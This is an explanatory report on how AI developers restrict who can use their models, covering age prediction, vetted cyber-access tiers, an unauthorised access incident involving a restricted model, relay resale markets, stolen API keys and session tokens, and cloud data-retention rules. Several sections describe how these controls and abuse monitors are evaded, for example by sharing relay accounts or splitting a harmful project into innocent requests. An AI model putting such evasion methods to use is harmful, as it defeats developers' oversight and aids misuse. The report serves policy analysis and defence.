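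OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them different settings. It began using age prediction in January 2026. The prediction is based on how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have stated, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026). It can also draw on the topics of conversation. A prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and OpenAI applies the safer settings when it is unsure. Since August, OpenAI has given a separate version to anyone who is predicted to be a minor or who states an age from 13 to 17, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026). This version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

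The system mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, it classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would get the adult settings. The error rate became public during a dispute over a planned "adult mode" that would produce erotic content, and OpenAI postponed that feature. The rate may have fallen since then.

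OpenAI has published no comparable figure for adults classed as minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from some of them. Because adults far outnumber minors on ChatGPT, even a low error rate would affect many people. For illustration, misjudging 2% of 800 million adults would affect 16 million people, more than the number of minors the system missed. OpenAI could catch more minors by classifying every doubtful account as a teenager's, but this would restrict more adults.

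An adult misclassified as a minor can still use the account, with teen protections on. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. If Persona confirms the user is an adult, the restrictions come off. The consequences of a mistake are fairly mild, which is probably why OpenAI can act on a guess. Anthropic's mistakes are more serious for the user, who loses the account until an appeal succeeds.

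Correctly identifying a user as a teenager protects them only if the teen version works. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group. Testers posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent, and ChatGPT is supposed to alert the parent if the child may be in serious danger. One tester spent 15 minutes discussing cutting herself without triggering an alert, and conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder didn't trigger one either. Some of the other protections did work.

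### What stronger identity checks cost

OpenAI could reduce its errors by requiring an identity document from everyone. When it first announced that it might ask some users for ID, it called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The size of the compromise depends on what data each company keeps or can see. Persona deletes ChatGPT users' documents and selfies within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Anthropic doesn't copy the images, but it can view them on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, so it could connect a person's legal name with their conversations.

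Users also have to trust Persona. Earlier in 2026, researchers found that it had been checking people's biometric data against government watchlists, and the chat service Discord dropped its plans to use the company, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic says its contract allows Persona to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention, but users can't check whether Persona complies.

Strict document rules make forgery harder but exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic refuses photocopies, mobile driver's licences and temporary paper IDs, which are the only identification some people have. The procedure can also be an obstacle. On AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, one person describes in the post *Help with age verification* how they had to find a second device to scan a code for Claude's age check. They managed it only because they had enough sight to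 see where the code was.

Checks cost the provider money and may drive away customers who object to them, so Anthropic asks only some users for documents. According to the Miami Herald, an Anthropic engineer said the June policy change applied to a "small subset" of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. But Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* notes that the policy doesn't specify what triggers a check.

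Even universal checks would only establish who verified the account, not who is typing. OpenAI stops predicting age once a user has verified, so a child who borrows a parent's verified account gets the adult settings and no further age check. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, checking everyone's documents seems disproportionate if the aim is to keep teenagers away from romantic role-play. Document checks are easier to justify for a model that only a few thousand people need and that could do serious damage if misused.

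## Releasing the strongest version only to vetted users

A developer can avoid checking everyone's documents if only a few customers need a model's most dangerous abilities. It can sell the model widely with strict safeguards and give approved customers the same model with fewer. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards seem to make little difference to most users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

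Someone who wants to misuse the less restricted version can jailbreak the public one, apply for approval under false pretences, or use an approved user's account. Vetting works mainly against false applicants and does much less to prevent the use of borrowed accounts.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had no public version. It judged that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and said it didn't plan to make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

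Anthropic seems to have chosen partners mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Important organisations aren't necessarily well defended, so Anthropic required the new partners to meet its security requirements before getting access, though the announcement doesn't list those requirements.

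### What the verification programmes check

Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail. Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier. Much of the permitted work is penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
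|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

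An individual who applies for Defense Access goes through Anthropic's usual identity check and describes their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must also document the company's security programme, name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and offer proof of skill, such as professional certifications. An established testing firm can apply with a single credential, such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

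These checks verify a user's identity and competence better than their intentions. For example, a front company that employs skilled hackers could legitimately earn credit for discovering a vulnerability.

Anthropic also asks organisations to attest to certain security controls, which for Red Team Access include phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce some of its conditions itself. On its developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and every workspace loses access if the organisation exceeds its cap on users. For background checks, Anthropic appears to rely on the organisation's attestation.

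Approved users get fewer refusals for the work their tier covers. Every tier still prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also stay on, so someone who steals a penetration tester's password gets no extra help with pathogens. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Google has also widened access to its models for trusted biosecurity researchers and governments, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

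The cyber programme also loosens the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, whose ordinary versions are available to the public. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, above Mythos 5.1's earlier 61.7%, so a programme limited to Mythos models would have left out a model that did better on that test.

OpenAI's scheme started with a broader group of users. In April 2026, the company announced that it was extending a more permissive model to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI expands Mythos rival to wider audience*. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

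OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three access levels respond to similar requests. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a tool that detects vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the demonstration but declines to run it against a live server, which GPT-5.5-Cyber will do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

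The request in OpenAI's example gives the server's address but no evidence that the user is authorized to attack it. OpenAI vets the person in advance and then largely trusts them about each target. That is reasonable for most professionals, but anyone else who uses a professional's account gets the same trust.

Google vets organisations through its Fairwind Program, which opened in September 2026 to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology companies. It had more than 650 partners at launch (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to their own security teams, must track which employees use the model and how, and may not share or resell it.

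At the end of that month, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to Fairwind members and its own staff before anyone else. According to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026), they received a version without the cyber guardrails. Google planned to release Argon to developers and consumers after strengthening the safeguards.

### The Mythos Preview incident

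On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The article relied on documents and an anonymous source. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

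Bloomberg reported that one member of the group that accessed Mythos without authorization worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group combined this person's access with information from elsewhere. The members were interested in unreleased models and used Mythos for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

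Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. It didn't confirm how many people were involved, when they got in or what they did, and it seems to have published no findings since.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the group kept its access for two weeks and still had it when the story appeared. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out that the group also had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The group happened to have a harmless purpose, but nothing in the reported method would have kept out someone with worse intentions.

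### More partners, more people

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, said a leak was bound to happen. He said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. Curious members of one forum did get access, which is weak evidence for his conclusion about China, though it suggests that a capable intelligence service could have done the same.

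Even a small risk per user adds up across many users. Suppose 200 organisations each have 25 approved users, and every user independently has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of no leaks that year is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. With 100 users per organisation, it rises to about 86%. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations after its June expansion, and 25 is the cap for Specialized Access.

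Approved organisations are not equally careful, so the restriction is only about as strong as the least careful of them, or the least careful of their contractors. Once Anthropic approves an organisation, its administrator can add people without a new application. For the two higher tiers, the people added must belong to the team named in the original application. Under Google's scheme, the partner also decides which members of its security teams get access. The developer therefore depends on the partner's hiring and password practices, which it mostly can't see.

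The April incident shows that the developer's own suppliers belong on this list. According to Bloomberg, the person with access worked for an Anthropic contractor, not for a Glasswing partner, so stricter vetting of the partners would not have kept the group out.

Approved firms also need separate permission from Anthropic before they use their access to serve customers. Otherwise, one approved firm could pass its access on to thousands of unvetted people. A firm may get permission to do security work for clients if its staff run the model and review everything the client receives. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

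### Whether a small population is easier to police

A lapse at one approved organisation matters less if the developer can find it and close the account. With a few hundred approved organisations, the developer knows whom to contact about unusual activity and can compare an organisation's requests with the work described in its application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Giving the same attention to each of Fable's users would be impractical.

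However, requests that would raise suspicion from a member of the public are routine among vetted users. A penetration tester may ask every day for code to break into a server, so a thief using the tester's login may not stand out. If the forum group really stuck to harmless tasks, it was hard to notice because its requests didn't look suspicious. Reviewers may also be unable to see the requests. Google Cloud logs use of the cyber-permissive Argon but by default exempts customers with a master agreement from human review.

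The number of vetted users is also growing. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Every tier of its programme now includes Mythos models. In April only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by October an individual with an ordinary paid subscription could apply for its successor. Defense Access is less permissive than the higher tiers, so this isn't the same as giving everyone the April model. But each expansion weakens an argument that relies on the users being few and known.

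### Whether defenders used the delay

A restriction that eventually fails can still be useful if it gives defenders a head start. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, calls this an "adaptation window" in which they can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months of June 2026, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

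Defenders seem to have used the time. Before the April announcement, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers had patched it. Later that month, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla's figure is better evidence because it counts flaws that were fixed. Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, so many of the 10,000 may still have been open.

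The period of exclusive access was short. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. It released Fable 5 a week later, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and Amazon's researchers soon got past its safeguards. Nine weeks is long enough for Mozilla to repair a browser that updates itself, but probably not for a water utility that must schedule downtime to replace old software.

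Defenders who find a flaw have to get it fixed before attackers find it. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that the security company Wiz used Argon to discover a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The vulnerability exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google didn't say whether anyone had patched it.

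## Resold and stolen access

The forum group that used Mythos Preview without permission relied on one member's job at a contractor. Most people shut out of a model don't need such a contact, because they can buy access to a pool of accounts run by a relay (Chinese developers call these "transfer stations"), often for much less than the official price. Others steal a paying customer's login or key. In both cases, the name on the account no longer shows who is using it.

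### What a relay hides

Someone who hides their location with a VPN still needs an account of their own, and usually a foreign phone number and payment card to open it. A relay makes all of these unnecessary. The customer pays the relay's operator, gets a key issued by the operator, and sends requests to the operator's server. The server forwards each request to the developer through one of the relay's accounts, then returns the answer.

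The requests seem to come from the relay's location, according to a 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab. The developer may have the account holder's genuine name, card and even passport, but it has no such information about the person who typed the request. Legitimate services such as OpenRouter also forward requests to many models, but under open agreements with the developers.

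Relays also make monitoring harder. If 50 people share an account, their requests can look like one customer's varied work, while one person's requests may be spread over dozens of accounts. Monitors that compare activity across accounts can still catch crude patterns such as mass-produced spam, but Qian expects them to do much worse against someone who deliberately divides a harmful project into innocent parts. When the developer bans an account, the relay can move its customers to another one, and they may not notice.

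Qian argues that a terrorist could reach a model the same way a Chinese programmer does. This is right about access, but a classifier that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens blocks them whoever is asking. A relay can also sell only the access its own accounts have, so its customers get Fable with the safeguards on unless the operator has obtained a vetted account. Relays therefore weaken restrictions on who can use a model more than restrictions on what it can be used for, except where the developer needs to know a user's identity or history to recognise misuse.

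### Suppliers, operators and buyers

Few participants in this market do more than one or two jobs, according to Qian. Suppliers acquire accounts in bulk, along with the phone numbers, payment cards and verified identities that the accounts need. Operators run the relays, collect payment and replace accounts as developers ban them. Closing one relay leaves its suppliers and customers in place, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

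The buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, software companies and smaller resellers. Most seem to want cheap help with ordinary work. Chinese AI companies also use relays to collect answers for training rival models, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

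The trade is fairly open. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Chinese law requires AI services to register, and most relays don't, but Qian finds that the small ones usually go unpunished and that the government has little desire to cut its developers off from American models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security did warn developers about relays in June 2026, but the warning concerned leaks of the developers' own data.

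Qian gives a typical price of one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for use that would officially cost a dollar, and puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports discounts in the same range from research by Okta, a login security company. Some relays charge more. The forum post *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* gives a price of $7.50 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at the most reputable relays. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs $4.20 for the same amount. If those prices are typical, many buyers are paying extra for a better model.

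Operators can undercut the developer because somebody else often pays for the use:

- Developers and cloud companies give free credits to new customers, and suppliers open many accounts to collect them. Kirk reports that Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000.
- A flat-rate subscription at $200 a month can deliver far more than $200 worth of use at API prices, so an operator can divide one among several customers.
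- Some accounts run on stolen payment cards. Willison (2026) adds that relays also send requests through other companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, which leaves those companies with the bill.

An operator can also earn money by selling its customers' conversations, which pass through its server. These make good training data, especially when they record a programmer correcting and approving a model's work. Several Chinese developers have said that operators make their real profit this way and offer cheap access only to attract customers. Qian could not verify how often operators sell the conversations, or to whom.

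The payments leave some traces. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal in the days after American companies launched new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, says it cannot confirm the cause from its data. The rise could have come from rivals hurrying to copy a new model or from thousands of programmers who wanted to try it.

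### How many relays there are

Team Cymru, an internet security company, produced the best count of relay servers by scanning for them in 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the company confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so nearly nine in ten would have remained even if the largest host had removed all its relays.

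The 80,000 figure is a count of servers, not customers. Qian mentions developers who built their own relays to protect their privacy, so some of the servers may serve one person or a few friends, while others may serve thousands. The increase from 10,867 may reflect longer searching as well as new relays.

The count may also miss a large part of the market. Of the first 10,867 relays, 10,809 ran one of two free programs by the same developer. Willison describes a market that mostly uses a different family of programs. If Team Cymru recognised relays by their software, it could have missed many that ran other programs.

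Team Cymru examined traffic through one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to it, and over eight days in late August they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. The uploads average up to 3.5 gigabytes per address, which is a lot for people typing questions but not for software that sends whole files. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

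The researchers could not see any prompts or answers, so they could not tell whether anyone was copying a model's abilities or misusing it in some other way. They said the volume sent to Anthropic could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Ordinary programming with an AI agent would also produce that volume, since the agent sends long files and much of the earlier conversation with each request and often gets a short answer back. The study provides good evidence that there are many relays and that people in China use them heavily, but little evidence of what they use them for.

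### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

A relay's customer can't see which model answered. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examines what it calls shadow APIs, services that resell access in restricted regions, use the reseller's own credentials and don't disclose where requests go. Of 2,113 papers with published code from two major 2024 conferences, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same services elsewhere and found 17 of them in the code of 187 papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

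The team tested models from only three of the 17 services, although Qian describes the study as an audit of all 17. It bought access to eight models from each of the three and compared them with the official versions between September and December 2025. In the main test, a form of fingerprinting, the researchers sent a fixed set of questions and checked which known model's answers were most similar to the replies. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. For example, the replies from one service's GPT-4o-mini most closely matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model.

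The fingerprint was right 96% of the time in tests on models the researchers ran themselves, but some of its results are hard to believe. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, and a seller trying to save money would have little reason to supply one. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 matched the small model GLM-4-9B, yet it scored only two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored just 3% on the same competition. The two services were probably supplying something much stronger than GLM-4-9B, at least some of the time.

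A model can also pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three services, though its fingerprint matched at all of them. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model but reduced how much it could reason, which saves money. Price had no measurable relation to the loss of accuracy, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest one.

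Because of this cheating, the number of relay customers overstates how many people use the restricted model. Somebody who pays for GPT-5 and gets a small free model has not evaded OpenAI's restrictions. The study can't be used to estimate the size of this effect because it doesn't show how many requests each service handled. According to the study, safety researchers who test a model through a relay may also be measuring a different one.

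### Stolen keys and sessions

Thieves can also use a real customer's account, a practice known as LLMjacking. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described people selling stolen access to users whom AI companies had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries. It put the potential cost to a victim at more than $100,000 a day.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims were finance, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific, and that thieves ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day at some of them. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some victims lost $1 million before anyone cut off the access. It also describes a service with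 an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, which Google believes runs on stolen keys. At the relay price of 14 cents per dollar of use, $100,000 worth of stolen access would sell for about $14,000.

A thief can often use someone's account without the password. After a customer logs in, the website stores a session token in their browser so that they don't have to log in again. Anyone who copies the token can continue the session without passing an identity check, because the customer has already passed it. In August 2026, criminals posted data on Telegram that malicious software had stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Okta analysed the data and found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, as well as dozens of working API keys.

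The victim does not have to be an AI customer. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a break-in in which the attacker entered a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. The AI provider could mistake this for an established business trying a new product.

When access is stolen, the victim eventually gets a bill, which doesn't happen with relays that run on free credits. A large bill can expose the theft within days, but a thief who uses a flat-rate subscription sparingly may go unnoticed for much longer.

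Specialised gangs now search for access to steal. Researchers at Pillar Security set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. They traced the activity to a supply chain for finding exposed servers, checking that they work and selling access to them. Because the attacks were on decoys, the figure doesn't show how many real companies had access stolen.

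Criminals may not know whose model they are using. In August 2026, researchers found that a chatbot sold to criminals was a relay that resold access to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI can close the accounts behind such a product but would have trouble finding the people responsible. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes middlemen who take cryptocurrency, ask for no identification and pay for an account on the attacker's behalf. When the developer bans the account, the attacker can buy a new one cheaply, and the payment records lead only to the middleman.

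### Whether countermeasures raise prices or reduce volume

Bans affect relays mainly by raising their costs. In an invented example, an operator pays $10 for an account and gets $200 worth of use from it before the developer closes it. Each dollar of use costs the operator 5 cents, so selling it for 14 cents makes a good profit. If the developer closes the account after only $20 of use, each dollar of use costs 50 cents, and the operator must charge more or stop. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of success. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 could have cost relays a great deal or very little, depending on how much use each account had already delivered.

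Identity checks also add a cost per account. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, and cites an earlier black market in which iris scans for the identity project Worldcoin sold for under $30. If getting someone to pass a check costs about as much, opening an account for $5 of free credit would not be worthwhile, but the cost would hardly matter for an account with thousands of dollars in startup credits. Developers and cloud companies could also offer smaller credits, which would raise relays' costs directly but penalise honest startups.

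Okta recommends passkeys, login credentials that are hard to share or create in bulk, and says it has not seen them used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells login security, and fraudsters may be choosing services that don't require passkeys. A passkey also doesn't stop a thief from copying the session token after the customer logs in.

Payment checks cover only part of the market. An AI developer can reject suspicious cards used to pay it directly, but a relay's customers pay the relay, often through WeChat or Alipay, and an American developer doesn't see those payments. Tracing cryptocurrency may help investigators identify some operators, and governments could then prosecute them, but most of the services in Chainalysis' survey did not accept cryptocurrency.

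Team Cymru gave AI providers the addresses of the relays it had found. Sharing such lists helps because each provider otherwise sees only the relays that contact it. Neither Team Cymru nor the providers seem to have published what happened next, and the effect may be brief. According to the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies already switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A relay can also send its traffic through a home internet connection, so the provider may see an address that isn't on the list.

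Limits on individual keys reduce the volume of unauthorized use most directly. A company can cap what each key may spend and accept requests only from its own network, as Okta advises. A thief who steals a key capped at $500 a day can't run up more than $500 in charges a day, regardless of the market price of stolen access. However, the customer usually has to set these limits, and someone who opened an account to resell access has no reason to.

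The price evidence so far doesn't suggest that enforcement has made relays expensive. Qian found discounts of 70% to 90% soon after Anthropic introduced document checks in April 2026, and Kirk reported the same range in September. These are rough figures for different parts of the market, so a moderate price rise could have gone unnoticed. For stolen accounts, however, Mitchell reports Google's finding that the average price more than doubled during 2026, and attributes this to demand. Enforcement could also have raised the price by making stolen accounts scarcer, but sales would then have fallen, whereas growing demand would have increased them. Nobody has published sales figures, and the price rise alone doesn't show which of the two caused it.

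There is no public estimate of how many people use relays, what share of any developer's traffic relays account for, or how much of that use is harmful. Outsiders can't measure any of this well, but developers hold some of the records. If developers published every six months how much use the typical relay account had delivered before they closed it, outsiders could tell whether bans were getting faster.

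## Enforcing a developer's terms on other companies' clouds

A developer may know as little about people who use its model through another company's cloud as it does about the customers of an unauthorized relay, although with the cloud everyone has agreed to the arrangement. Many businesses reach Claude or OpenAI's GPT models through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) or Microsoft Foundry, because they already store data with one of those companies and buy other services from it. The developer's terms still apply, but the developer lacks some of the information and powers it needs to enforce them.

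### From the user to the model

Suppose a small software company makes an app that uses Claude, through Bedrock, to draft letters for estate agents. When an estate agent types a request, the app adds its own instructions, and the company's server sends both to Bedrock under the company's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Claude runs on AWS's computers, and the answer returns by the same route.

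The app company knows the most about the estate agent. It has the agent's login, probably an email address and perhaps a payment card. It can read the conversation, and it can close that one account without affecting anyone else. AWS knows the app company but not the estate agent. It can suspend the company's access to a single model or to all of Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS's computers process the text, but its staff ordinarily have access to it only when AWS investigates abuse. Anthropic is furthest from the user. Its *Service Specific Terms* state that supplying models through AWS's and Google's clouds gives it no access to customers' prompts or answers there, with an exception for its most capable models.

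A company that builds an app with Claude on Amazon Bedrock has a contract with Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic, not AWS, as the seller of Claude, so the company accepts Anthropic's own terms. The terms dated 18 August 2025 require the customer and its users to follow Anthropic's Usage Policy and its list of supported regions. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, must tell Anthropic if it believes someone has broken into the account, and must answer reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses the model.

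The estate agent has not signed any of these terms, so Anthropic's rules reach the agent only if the app company writes them into its own terms and enforces them. The company has a financial reason to do so, because it must defend Anthropic and cover the damages if someone else sues over a user's forbidden use.

Anthropic may suspend a customer whose users break the rules, but on Bedrock it needs AWS to do it. After the export directive of June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. The request was simple because it covered every customer. To stop one estate agent, Anthropic would have to learn of the misuse and get the app company to identify the person. If the company refused, Anthropic could cut off the whole app, including its honest users.

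### What each cloud stores and who reads it

Bedrock customers choose a data retention mode for an account or project, and each model has a minimum mode. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require a mode in which AWS stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, according to AWS's *Data retention* (November 2026 or later). AWS does not pass the text to Anthropic. If AWS suspects a breach, it may email the customer for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

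AWS stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, whichever mode the customer chooses. This gap in the records matters because every cyber operation in Anthropic's September threat report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models.

For most of its own models, Google stores prompts only when a classifier finds suspicious activity. It keeps them for up to 90 days, and its staff may read them. Customers with a master agreement, a separate contract that large organisations typically negotiate, are exempt by default. They are also exempt from human review when they use the cyber-permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon. According to Google Cloud, Google does log that model's prompts and answers inside the customer's own environment, and may convert them into anonymised "shingles" (short overlapping text fragments) to look for patterns.

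The exemption doesn't seem to extend to the most capable models from other developers. A customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July 2026, before using Fable, Mythos or one of several recent GPT models. The addendum overrides the customer's earlier choices about data and lets Google store all prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. Google's staff may read them where necessary. A customer can avoid this if the model's developer approves zero data retention for the project. The same rules cover recent Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them with the looser safeguards of Anthropic's cyber programme.

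Under one of Microsoft Foundry's two arrangements, Microsoft sells and runs OpenAI's models itself, and tells customers that OpenAI can't see their prompts. Microsoft says automated systems look for signs of abuse and may select a sample of flagged prompts for its employees to read. Customers with a Microsoft account team, or in certain programmes, can apply to have this human review and the related storage of prompts turned off, though Microsoft warns that the criteria may be stricter for some advanced models. Automated checks can continue for exempt customers, so Microsoft can suspect abuse without being able to read the prompts involved. If it detects severe or repeated abuse, it can limit the customer's access or ask them to accept human review again.

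Anthropic offers Claude through Microsoft Foundry but runs Fable and Mythos there only on its own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Some smaller models can run on Microsoft's computers instead. Microsoft then keeps the stored text, including anything flagged for Anthropic to review, while Anthropic receives classifier scores and account identifiers. So a customer who buys Fable through Microsoft has a much more direct relationship with Anthropic than one who buys it through Amazon.

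| Model and cloud | Stored text | Who may read it | Who can be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All, up to 30 days | AWS staff | Customers eligible for zero data retention |
| OpenAI's commercial models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers who ask |
| Claude Fable and recent GPT models on Google | All, up to 30 days | Google staff | Projects that the developer approves |
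| Most of Google's own models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Master-agreement customers |
| Claude Fable on Foundry | All, at least 30 days | Anthropic staff, if flagged | Customers eligible for zero data retention |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Flagged samples | Microsoft staff | Managed customers whom Microsoft approves |

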